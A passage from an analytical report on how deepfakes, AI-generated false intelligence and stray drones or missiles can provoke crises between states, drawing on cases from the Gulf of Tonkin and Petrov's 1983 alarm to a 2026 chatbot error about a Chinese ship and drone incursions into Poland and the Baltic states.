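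Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, does seem to have fallen for a fake, though only after the shooting had stopped. He told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had praised his country's air force, but the quote came from a fabricated front page that had spread online. The mistake was embarrassing but harmless, and it shows that even a foreign minister with a diplomatic service to call on can repeat a fake that flatters his own side.

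Fakes about the Indian and Pakistani armed forces continued after the May 2025 ceasefire. In November 2025 an Indian Tejas fighter crashed at the Dubai Air Show, and within hours a deepfake showed India's air chief criticising the government for buying such jets. *A Nuclear Rivalry Enters The Deepfake Era*, published by BOOM, counts more than 30 BOOM fact-checks of synthetic media since the May conflict. It also traces a group of the accounts involved to Pakistan through X's location data, which does not show whether a government directed them.

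### When real evidence looks fake

The more fakes people see, the easier it becomes to dismiss something real as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". In May 2025 Pakistan said that it had shot down Indian jets, and social media users supported the claim with photographs of old, unrelated crashes. Fact-checkers exposed the photographs, and their readers could reasonably have concluded that the claim was false too. India had in fact lost jets, but it did not confirm this until almost a month after the fighting began. In the meantime, the Indian government blocked The Wire, an independent news site, for about a day, until the site agreed to take down an article that reported Pakistan's claim about a French-made jet.

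Some people asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, whether the reports from Karachi were true. Rizvi found that it often gave outdated or hallucinated answers that made the false reports more credible. BOOM documented at least six cases in which Grok gave a distorted or false summary of events during the crisis.

A large number of fakes can make a genuine warning hard to believe. Suppose an intelligence agency collects 100 clips of foreign generals ordering an attack. Its detection software passes 95% of genuine clips and mistakenly passes 10% of fakes. If half the clips are genuine, a clip that passes has about a 90% chance of being real. If only one of the 100 is genuine, a clip that passes has about a 9% chance. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the agency would be right to doubt any clip that passed, including the real one.

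Doubts about whether recordings are real could also spoil an attempt to calm a crisis. A government whose drone had strayed might release a recording of its operator struggling to regain control, and a rival that wanted a confrontation could call it a deepfake. Dismissing real evidence as fake is not yet known to have determined the outcome of any crisis between states. Such a case would be hard to detect, because officials who disbelieve real evidence rarely admit their mistake publicly.

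### The German election of 2025

An election forger usually wants to influence voters, not to provoke the target government into attacking someone. The forgery itself is the hostile act, and any dispute between states begins once that government finds out who was behind it.

Two days before Germany's federal election of 23 February 2025, the government said its security agencies had identified fake videos of ballot manipulation as part of a Russian campaign. The campaign, which researchers call Storm-1516, also targeted two candidates for chancellor, Robert Habeck of the Greens and the conservative Friedrich Merz, according to Connor (2025), in *Germany summons Russian ambassador over 'hybrid' attacks*. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Germany summons Russian ambassador over alleged sabotage, cyberattacks and election interference* (2025) reports that Martin Giese, a foreign ministry spokesman,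 said the campaign's methods included deepfake image sequences, fake news sites and fabricated witness statements.

Germany summoned the Russian ambassador, Sergei Nechayev, on 12 December, almost ten months after the vote. It named two organisations, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise in Moscow and the Two-Headed Eagle Movement, and said that Russian military intelligence supported them, according to Ukrinform's *German MFA summons Russian ambassador over national security threat*. Germany promised countermeasures with its European partners and backed new sanctions on individuals. The Russian embassy called the accusations "baseless, unfounded and absurd".

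German officials could expose the fake ballots before the vote because they run the elections and know what a real ballot looks like, but they took much longer to formally accuse a foreign state. The delay gave anger time to subside. It is hard to say how much of Germany's response was due to the forgeries, because the government raised them together with a 2024 cyberattack on its air traffic control authority, which alone might have led to a diplomatic summons.

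Governments also struggle to show that a fake changed an election result, which weakens the case for anything harsher than sanctions. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that questions remain about whether these campaigns shift public opinion. A close election could be more dangerous, because the losing side would have a strong motive to believe that forgeries decided it and to demand retaliation.

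### Forgeries in 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had closed ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators, who mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, had used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, though, and OpenAI warned that they took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

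The operators' most successful operation led to a real event. They said they had used a fake email address that appeared to belong to an education authority in Lima, Peru, to tell schools to hold activities about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a wartime nationalist whom some Ukrainians admire and many Poles revile, because his movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one such activity took place, according to Peruvian press coverage cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A Polish news report about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who profess support for Bandera.

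Deepfake detection software would not have helped, because a school in Lima, Peru, really had held the event. Only the instruction behind it was false. OpenAI put the campaign in the fifth of six categories on a scale of how far an operation spreads, the first campaign it had rated so highly, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Even so, the visible result was one politician's proposal, and Poland and Ukraine did not have a diplomatic crisis.

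OpenAI saw signs of a link to a Russian network known as the Company. Forbidden Stories reports that journalists who obtained the network's internal documents found it had also promoted a baseless story about a military conflict between Argentina and Chile. In one version, described by The Odessa Journal, Chile had arrested saboteurs sent by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to attack a gas pipeline. The network had budgeted about $280,000 for some 250 articles in Argentine media, though all 15 outlets the journalists interviewed denied taking money from Russian agents.

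Of these cases, this one comes closest to an outsider trying to start a quarrel between two neighbours. Nothing suggests that either government acted on it. Argentina and Chile almost went to war in 1978 over islands in the Beagle Channel, but settled the dispute by treaty in 1984. The same story about India and Pakistan in the week after the Pahalgam attack would have been far more dangerous.

The latest case shows how easily friendly governments can deal with a fake. In early December 2026 a video on X appeared to show the EU's ambassador to India, Jean-Eric Paquet, making critical remarks about the country. India's foreign ministry published a screenshot stamped "fake", and the EU's delegation in Delhi issued its own alert, according to IANS's *MEA debunks fake video featuring EU Ambassador, warns against AI-generated content* (2026). Neither said who had made the video. India and the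 EU expected to sign a trade agreement later that month, so both had a strong interest in ending the matter quickly. India's denial was especially useful because the remarks would have insulted India. Qatar also promptly denied its fake in 2017, but the governments that claimed to be offended chose not to believe the denial.

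## False intelligence produced with AI

People usually make deepfakes to deceive, but an AI model can produce false information by accident when it hallucinates. Its mistake can end up in an intelligence report, which officials are much more likely to believe than a video on social media. In spring 2026, a mistake of this kind nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The Chinese ship

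CNN broke the story on 18 September 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The Israeli news site ynet gives one of the fullest retellings of CNN's account in *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026):

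1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, then circulated it.
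4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and they called the operation off.

All of this comes from anonymous sources, and some parts have more support than others. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces a long extract from CNN's text. Four sources told CNN about the plan to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

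CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound. The most important unknown is why officials rechecked the intelligence. If American forces always do so before they board a foreign ship, the system worked, though late, but if one officer happened to have doubts that day, the United States avoided the boarding by luck.

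Some later accounts contain errors. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* places the incident in September, as Washington awaited a visit from Xi Jinping, but CNN reported that it happened in spring. The Jerusalem Post also credits a special operations analyst with finding the mistake. According to CNN, other officials found it in the analyst's report.

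The danger of war was probably lower than CNN's source suggested. A merchant crew would be unlikely to fight an armed boarding party. The United States might also have had a legal argument for boarding, since a state at war may stop and search neutral ships that it suspects of carrying contraband to its enemy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in December 2025 that an American special operations team had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean the month before and seized military-related cargo on its way from China to Iran. No crisis followed that raid, but a raid on a Chinese ship over an accusation about nuclear weapons would have been more serious, especially if someone had died or the Americans had found nothing and refused to admit it.

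Unlike the other starting events described so far, this one involved no act by China, yet the United States came close to responding, which is the sixth of the seven steps from event to crisis. Beijing may not have known there was anything to explain, in which case it could not have issued a prompt denial like the one that ended the alarm over the 2008 hoax call to Pakistan's president.

The disclosure did little visible damage to relations, and Xi attended a state dinner at the White House six days later. Both governments had good reasons to let the matter pass, since they were preparing for a summit and nobody had been hurt. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who used the case to argue for joint work on AI safety. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University,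 said this need not involve sharing algorithms or military models.

### The Yinhe affair

An earlier mistake about a Chinese cargo gives some idea of what might have happened if the Americans had gone ahead. In July 1993 the United States told China it had intelligence that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship bound for the Gulf, was taking thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make chemical weapons, to Iran. Beijing investigated and denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited in international waters for about three weeks, unable to complete its voyage.

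The governments eventually agreed to an inspection at Dammam in Saudi Arabia. Saudi and Chinese officials searched the cargo in late August and early September, with American experts present, and found neither chemical. China demanded an apology and compensation. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence.

The inspection worked much like the commission of inquiry after the Dogger Bank shooting. It gave Washington an alternative to force and Beijing a chance to prove its case in front of witnesses. But China had to accept a search it considered humiliating, and the affair became a lasting grievance there. China was also weaker then, with a much smaller navy. In 2026 Beijing would have been less willing to let its ship drift for weeks, and a surprise boarding would have given it no chance to agree to an inspection.

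The *Yinhe* affair is also a reason not to blame AI too quickly for what happened in 2026, since American intelligence made a very similar mistake 33 years earlier without a chatbot. Many chemicals and machine parts have both civilian and military uses, so a manifest can be ambiguous even to an expert. AI seems to have made the error easier to produce, because one analyst could draw the wrong conclusion and turn it into an official-looking report, perhaps without any colleague having to agree.

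### The Gulf of Tonkin

In August 1964 a false report led to military action. On 2 August, three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported another attack and spent hours firing at radar contacts, but there were almost certainly no boats there.

Captain John Herrick, who commanded the two ships, began to doubt the reported attack almost at once. Early in the afternoon, Washington time, he reported that "freak weather effects" on the radar and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the contacts. He added that the crew of the *Maddox* had made no visual sightings, and suggested a complete evaluation before any further action. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and the admiral in charge of the Pacific looked for confirmation and thought they had found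 it in intercepted North Vietnamese messages. President Lyndon Johnson announced retaliation on television shortly before midnight, and American aircraft bombed North Vietnamese bases.

Robert Hanyok, an NSA historian, later reviewed the original intercepts. In *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a study declassified in 2005, he concluded that no attack had taken place on 4 August. Analysts had read one message as an order to attack, but it was about salvaging the boats damaged on the 2nd. Hanyok found that the agency had given the administration only the intercepts that supported the claim of an attack, and had left out a much larger number that did not fit. He thought the analysts were trying to cover up their early mistakes, and he found no sign that politicians had told them to.

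The check failed because the people doing it saw only a selection of the evidence. The intercepts also seemed more objective than the frightened sailors' confused accounts, although both depended equally on someone's interpretation.

On 7 August, Congress passed a resolution authorising Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia, by 416 votes to none in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. He relied on it to send combat troops the following year. But the administration had drafted a version of the resolution months before, so the false report was partly a pretext as well as a mistake. The United States might well have gone to war in Vietnam without the report, but Johnson would have found it harder to get near-unanimous support if Congress had known how weak the evidence was.

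### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of America's nuclear bombers and missiles. Missile crews went on higher alert and fighters took off. The plane from which the president was supposed to command a nuclear war also took off, but the president was not on board.

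The attack was a simulation. Data from a test scenario had somehow got into the live warning system, and the screens displayed it as they would real missiles. Officers resolved the alarm within minutes by checking the satellites and radars directly, none of which had detected a launch. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". NORAD later moved such testing to a separate facility.

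The Soviet Union had its own alarm on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after it shot down the Korean airliner. A new satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. Petrov later said he had not been sure, but that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radars had detected no missiles. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered on the satellites as the flare of rocket engines.

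The common claim that Petrov saved the world may be exaggerated. He could not launch anything himself, and his superiors would also have had radar data to consult before they advised the Soviet leadership. Most of the details also come from Petrov's own recollections years later. But if he had reported that an attack was under way, his report would have used up several of the few minutes available, and others would have had to disprove it.

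The amount of time available does not explain why some of these checks held and others failed:

| Case | Time to check | Evidence that could expose the error | What officials did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin, 1964 | About ten hours | The full set of intercepts, and the captain's doubts | Relied on a selection of intercepts and ordered air strikes |
| NORAD, 1979 | Minutes | Data direct from satellites and radars | Checked the data and stood down |
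| Soviet alarm, 1983 | Minutes | Ground radars, and the small number of missiles | Reported a false alarm |
| *Yinhe*, 1993 | About six weeks | The cargo | Pursued the ship, then inspected it |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Unknown | The intelligence about the manifest | Re-examined the report just before boarding |

NORAD's officers had far less time than McNamara but better access to the original evidence. They could also quickly see that satellites and radars, which work in different ways, agreed with each other. An analyst's judgement about a cargo is harder to check against independent evidence, because there may be only one source.

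The comparison is skewed toward cases that were dramatic or whose files were declassified, because those are the ones historians know about. If an official quietly corrected a false report, or if nobody ever corrected it, the case is probably not in any book.

### How an error gains authority

Few commanders would board a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's guess, but this guess looked like an established fact by the time it reached them. There are four main reasons a mistake can gain authority in this way without any new evidence.

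**Lost provenance.** The provenance of a piece of intelligence is the record of where it came from and what people or machines have done to it since. Each time someone summarises a report, they tend to leave out some of that record. An analyst might know that a finding about nuclear components is a chatbot's interpretation of one line in a manifest. The officer who reads the summary learns only that "intelligence indicates" nuclear components, and the pilot sent to act on it is told nothing about the evidence.

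Intelligence agencies were receiving false intelligence long before AI. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball made up a story that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons and told it to German intelligence. The Germans passed his claims to the American military's Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated around a hundred reports based on them. The number of reports made it look as if there was a great deal of evidence, though they all relied on one man. The CIA did not get to interview Curveball until 2004, a year after Secretary of State Colin Powell had presented the claims to the UN Security Council and the United States had invaded Iraq.

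AI could make this kind of false confirmation more common. Suppose a mistaken report about a ship goes into a government database. A week later, another analyst asks a different chatbot about the same ship, and the chatbot retrieves the report and repeats its conclusion, which now appears to have two sources. A person could make the same error, but would be more likely to remember seeing the claim before.

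AI can also produce false intelligence without hallucinating, by passing on outdated information as if it were current. Three senators cited press reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data for an American strike in Minab, Iran. In what appears to be the same case, Military Times reported that US Central Command had drawn up target coordinates from intelligence that did not show that a school was there, according to people briefed on preliminary findings.

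American analysts are supposed to describe their sources and say how confident they are. The standard format is partly meant to help readers find this information, but readers also take it as a sign that a trained person did the work. Until recently that was reasonable, because writing a report in the right style took training and effort. A chatbot can now produce the style in seconds, including fluent statements about sources and confidence, whatever the quality of the analysis. The NORAD screens misled people in a similar way by showing simulated missiles in the same format as real ones.

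People are especially inclined to trust a machine that is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. A reader who doesn't know a machine was involved won't know to be more careful. In the ship case, the analyst presumably trusted the chatbot, and everyone else trusted the analyst.

Officials have limited time to check a claim about a ship, because the ship keeps moving and may soon be in port or in another state's waters. In wartime, officers also have many other things to do. But a ship is slow compared with a missile, so officials would usually have at least some hours to ask where the claim came from. The pressure comes largely from the operation itself. Once crews are armed and aircraft are in the air, anyone who wants to stop and check has to justify the delay, although the burden should be on those who want to go ahead.

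These effects can make several layers of review much weaker than they look. As an invented example, suppose that a command produces 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year and that 1% of them, or 100, contain a serious error. Three people review each report, and each would catch 80% of the errors by going back to the original evidence. If all three do so, and their mistakes are independent, about one bad report a year gets through (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8). If the second and third reviewers assume that the first has checked, 20 get through, even though every report still has three signatures. Most errors would concern something much less sensitive than a Chinese ship, but the difference is large enough to matter.

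### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists were studying automation bias well before chatbots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right, and the researchers told them the gauges were always reliable. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the gauges. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

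Those students had correct information in front of them and still went along with the machine. An officer reading an intelligence report is in a worse position, because the original evidence may be in another building or classified at a higher level. But the students had little training and nothing at stake, and professionals who knew that lives depended on the answer might take more care.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) examined who changes their answer in a military task after receiving advice, and whether this depends on how much they know about AI. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some participants received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was described to some as more competent and to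 others as less competent. Participants could then change their answer.

How much people relied on AI depended partly on how much they knew about it. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overestimate their ability. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and the adviser's supposed competence also made a difference.

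Petrov's behaviour fits this pattern, since he was an engineer who knew the Soviet warning system well enough to distrust it. But the experiment is a limited guide to intelligence work, because the participants were members of the public looking at pictures of aircraft, with no superior officer waiting for an answer. They also knew whether a suggestion came from a machine, which the officers reading about the Chinese ship apparently did not.

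Military officers may be warier of AI than the public. Paul Lushenko, an American army officer and researcher, ran a survey experiment among officers studying at US war colleges. He varied whether an AI system operated at the tactical or the strategic level, and whether a human or a machine oversaw it. He found that officers could support the use of AI systems they did not trust, which he calls a "trust paradox". His sample was far smaller than Horowitz and Kahn's, and he measured attitudes instead of behaviour. But the result suggests that scepticism may not offer much protection. An officer who distrusts chatbots in general may still use one when a report is due, or act on a report without asking how a colleague wrote it.

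American intelligence agencies were publicly cautious about generative AI as recently as 2024, when Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* reported that they thought it should be treated like a "crazy, drunk friend". But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a Pentagon strategy to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models, at every level of classification. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, this will create many users who know a little about AI, the group most likely to trust it too much. Good training could teach them enough to avoid this, but a short course might only add to their number.

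Oversight has not grown at the same rate. American officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, according to The Jerusalem Post. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports from a government audit that the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. The analyst wrote the report about the ship shortly afterwards, though there is no evidence that filling the other seven posts would have prevented it.

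After CNN's story, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the ship and the Minab strike, and to find out whether there had been other serious, undisclosed failures. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which calls for standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency can guarantee that, just as none can guarantee that its human analysts will never be wrong. A more realistic rule would require every report to state which conclusions came from an AI model and what evidence the model used. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Feng that analysts should still check claims against several sources. Both measures take time, and the Pentagon hopes to save time by using AI.

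## Drones and weapons that malfunction or stray

A drone that crashes leaves wreckage, unlike the mistake about the Chinese ship, which existed only in a report. Investigators can usually tell what type of drone it was and often which factory made it, so the third of the seven steps, deciding who is to blame, is easier than after a cyber intrusion. The fourth step is difficult because a government may know whose missile landed on its soil without knowing whether anyone meant to send it there. Most of the well-documented cases involved little or no AI, but they are the best evidence of how governments react to a machine that may have gone astray.

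### How a machine goes astray

Long-range drones usually navigate by satellite. A receiver works out its position from the timing of signals from satellites about 20,000 km away. The signals are so faint on arrival that a defender can jam them, or drown them out, with a modest transmitter. A jammed drone has to rely on its own motion sensors, whose errors add up. If its heading is five degrees off, it will be 26 km off course after 300 km. In spoofing, which is subtler, the defender broadcasts false signals that make the receiver calculate the wrong position. If those signals put a northbound drone 50 km east of where it really is, its autopilot will steer west to get back on course.

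A drone misdirected by false navigation signals appears to be working normally on a neighbouring state's radar, flying at a normal speed on a steady course across the border. The neighbour then has reason to suspect the sender of the signals as well as the drone's operator, because the sender may have been protecting a port or may have wanted the drone to cross the border.

A weapon can also work perfectly and hit the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew. Outsiders see only an accurate shot in such cases, because the evidence of a mistake is in the records of what the operators' screens showed, which only the state that fired has.

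When a remotely piloted drone loses its radio link, it follows a stored instruction, such as to circle or fly home. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland, failed to turn back because of a software fault, and flew into the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. Had the drone entered another country's airspace, that country's air force would have seen an aircraft ignoring radio calls, as an attacker would. Calling the operators would not have helped much, because they could not have turned it around until they regained control.

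A software fault can affect every machine that runs the same code. In February 2007 a group of American F-22 fighters lost their navigation systems when they crossed the International Date Line, and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. If a bug made ten drones turn towards a border together, they would look like a raid.

Systems that learn from data can fail even when no part is broken. Engineers test them on the terrain, weather and targets they expect, and can only partly predict how the systems will behave in other conditions. A drone that navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images might mistake one snowy valley for another and continue from the wrong position. Technicians inspecting the drone would find no defect, so its own government might need weeks to work out what had happened, while a suspicious neighbour would want an explanation much sooner.

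In each case, the neighbouring state has a radar track and perhaps some debris, but a deliberate attack could leave the same evidence. A state that wanted to probe another's defences would also have good reason to choose a type of drone known to stray.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft and helped the crew engage them. Seven minutes after the plane took off, the ship's captain fired two missiles at it, believing it was an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. All 290 people on board died.

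The Aegis computer correctly recorded the most important fact, that the airliner was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. An operator also linked the airliner to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The Navy's investigators thought that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The Russian lookouts at Dogger Bank made much the same mistake without a computer. Aegis used no machine learning, and people decided to fire.

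The crew had some reason to be nervous, because in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the *Stark*, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and said its pilot had made an error. The United States, which was leaning towards Iraq in its war with Iran, accepted this. Iran rejected the American explanation for shooting down the airliner and accused the United States of mass murder.

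Iran was too exhausted after eight years of war to retaliate on any scale. It accepted a UN ceasefire resolution two weeks after the shooting. Some historians think its leaders did so partly because they misread the accident as a sign that the United States was about to join the war against them. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting legal liability.

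### An Indian missile in Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It flew about 124 km beyond the border at more than twice the speed of sound and came down near the town of Mian Channu less than seven minutes after launch. It had no live warhead and hurt nobody, though it damaged some property.

Pakistan announced the incident the next day, and India admitted it the day after that. India at first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. In August its air force dismissed three officers for not following procedure, and it later told a court that the crew had left the missiles' launch connectors plugged in. The BrahMos steers itself after launch using conventional guidance, and AI had nothing to do with the accident.

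India's silence was the most dangerous part of the incident. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistani officials complained that India had not used it to warn them. The two countries' agreement on giving notice of missile tests covers only ballistic missiles. Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something about the launch seemed amiss. A single missile with no warhead and no obvious target would have been an unlikely way to start a war.

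The timing was also lucky, because a ceasefire in Kashmir had held for a year. The same missile would have been much harder to explain in the days after the Pahalgam killings of April 2025, or if it had hit one of the airliners flying in the area.

### Two deaths in Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, during a very large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a farm in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two men. The Associated Press soon reported, citing an American intelligence official, that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also blamed Russia. Poland put some forces on higher alert and considered requesting consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can do when it believes its security is threatened.

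The next morning in Bali, where many leaders were attending a G20 summit, President Joe Biden said the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely. Later that day, Poland and NATO concluded it was probably a Ukrainian S-300, an air-defence missile fired at the incoming Russian weapons. The Associated Press withdrew its story. The S-300 is a Soviet-era, radar-guided missile that uses no AI.

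Zelensky at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian. The correction came instead from allied tracking data, which reached the leaders before they had committed themselves to a response. Poland and NATO then put the ultimate blame on Russia for attacking Ukraine, which was reasonable and also spared them a quarrel with a friendly state.

### Drones over Poland in September 2025

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland over about seven hours, mostly from Belarus. Prime Minister Donald Tusk put the number at 21 (Liang, 2025, *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*), and Polish prosecutors later put it at more than 30. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three. Nobody was hurt, but a missile from a Polish fighter apparently wrecked the roof of a house.

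Many of the drones that entered Poland were Gerberas, cheap decoys that Russia sends ahead of its attack drones to keep Ukrainian air defences busy. The technical case for an accident is quite good. Meduza's *Poland's unwanted visitors* explains that Gerberas probably have basic satellite antennas that are easy to jam or spoof, while Russia's more expensive Geran attack drones have antennas designed to resist interference. Gerberas often veer off course, and some had already strayed into Belarus, Lithuania and Latvia, though never in such numbers. The drones that fell in Poland carried no explosives. Belarus, Russia's closest ally, said jamming had diverted the drones. It also said it had shot some down and had warned Poland they were coming.

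President Trump said the incursion "may have been a mistake". Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a ‘possible accident’* (2025) reports that Tusk rejected this the next day. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said the Kremlin had wanted to test NATO's readiness.

The number of drones suggests intent, although jamming can divert many at once. One burst of interference does not easily explain arrivals spread over seven hours, or crash sites from the eastern border to the far north of the country. Some of the drones also carried Polish SIM cards, which suggests somebody expected them to fly over Poland.

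Militarnyi's *Russia Equipped Drones for Poland Incursion With Extra Fuel Tanks* cites a pseudonymous Ukrainian analyst who said the Gerberas that crashed in Poland had a second fuel tank in the nose. This would be strong evidence that Russia meant them to reach Poland if the Gerberas it sent to Ukraine that night had only the usual single tank. If those also had two, the extra tank could just have been for flying longer routes around Ukrainian defences.

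The fuel tanks undermine Russia's denial. OSW's *Weaken, divide and deter* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw think tank, reports that Russia's defence ministry said it had designated no targets in Poland and that the drones could fly no more than 700 km. But the military analyst Mariusz Cielma told Polskie Radio that a drone without a warhead and with extra fuel can fly well beyond its nominal range, and wrecked Russian drones were in any case found in Polish fields. OSW has no doubt that the incursion was deliberate, and argues that Russia wanted to frighten Poles, turn them against Ukraine and divide NATO. Those motives are plausible, but they don't show intent, because Russia would have had them even if the drones had strayed by accident.

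A deliberate probe seems more likely than an accident. Russia may also have routed its decoys close to the border, knowing that some would cross and not minding if they did. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, called the incursion "reckless" and "unacceptable" whatever Russia had intended, so the alliance could respond without establishing intent.

Poland asked for consultations under Article 4. On 12 September NATO announced Eastern Sentry, a new air-defence mission for its eastern flank, and the UN Security Council met at Poland's request. Russia's defence ministry offered to discuss the incident with its Polish counterpart, and the Kremlin's spokesman complained that Poland had not made contact. Poland presumably thought talks would only give Russia another chance to deny everything.

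### Stray drones in the Baltic states

Many of the drones that strayed in 2026 were Ukrainian. On 23 March one crashed in Lithuania, whose radars had not detected it. Two days later drones also crashed in Latvia and Estonia, where one hit the chimney of a power plant without interrupting the electricity supply. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (Hyndle-Hussein, Chmielewski and Tarociński, 2026) concludes that the drones were probably flying to Russian oil ports when Russian electronic warfare diverted them. The three governments blamed the incidents on Russia as the aggressor, and Latvia saw no need for extra crisis measures.

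By May, stray drones were causing political trouble. A Ukrainian drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia (Höller, 2026, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*). The Latvian prime minister sacked the defence minister over the country's weak air defences and then had to resign too. On 19 May a Romanian F-16 shot down a drone over Estonia about 15 minutes after the drone crossed the border. The Estonian military told DW that there was heavy Russian jamming and spoofing at the time. The missile was the first that NATO's Baltic air mission had fired in defence of the alliance since 2004. The next day people in Vilnius sheltered in underground car parks. There had been no recent deaths or injuries, according to Associated Press' *Stray Ukrainian drones over Europe as Kyiv targets Russian oil exports* (2026).

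Governments disagree about who is at fault when Ukrainian drones enter the Baltic states, and a radar track could fit any of their accounts. In Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026), Ukraine claims to have intelligence that Russia steers the drones there on purpose. A senior Swedish military source says Ukraine deliberately flies them close to the border because Russia won't want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. Russia suggests that the Baltic states are letting Ukraine attack through their airspace, which they also deny.

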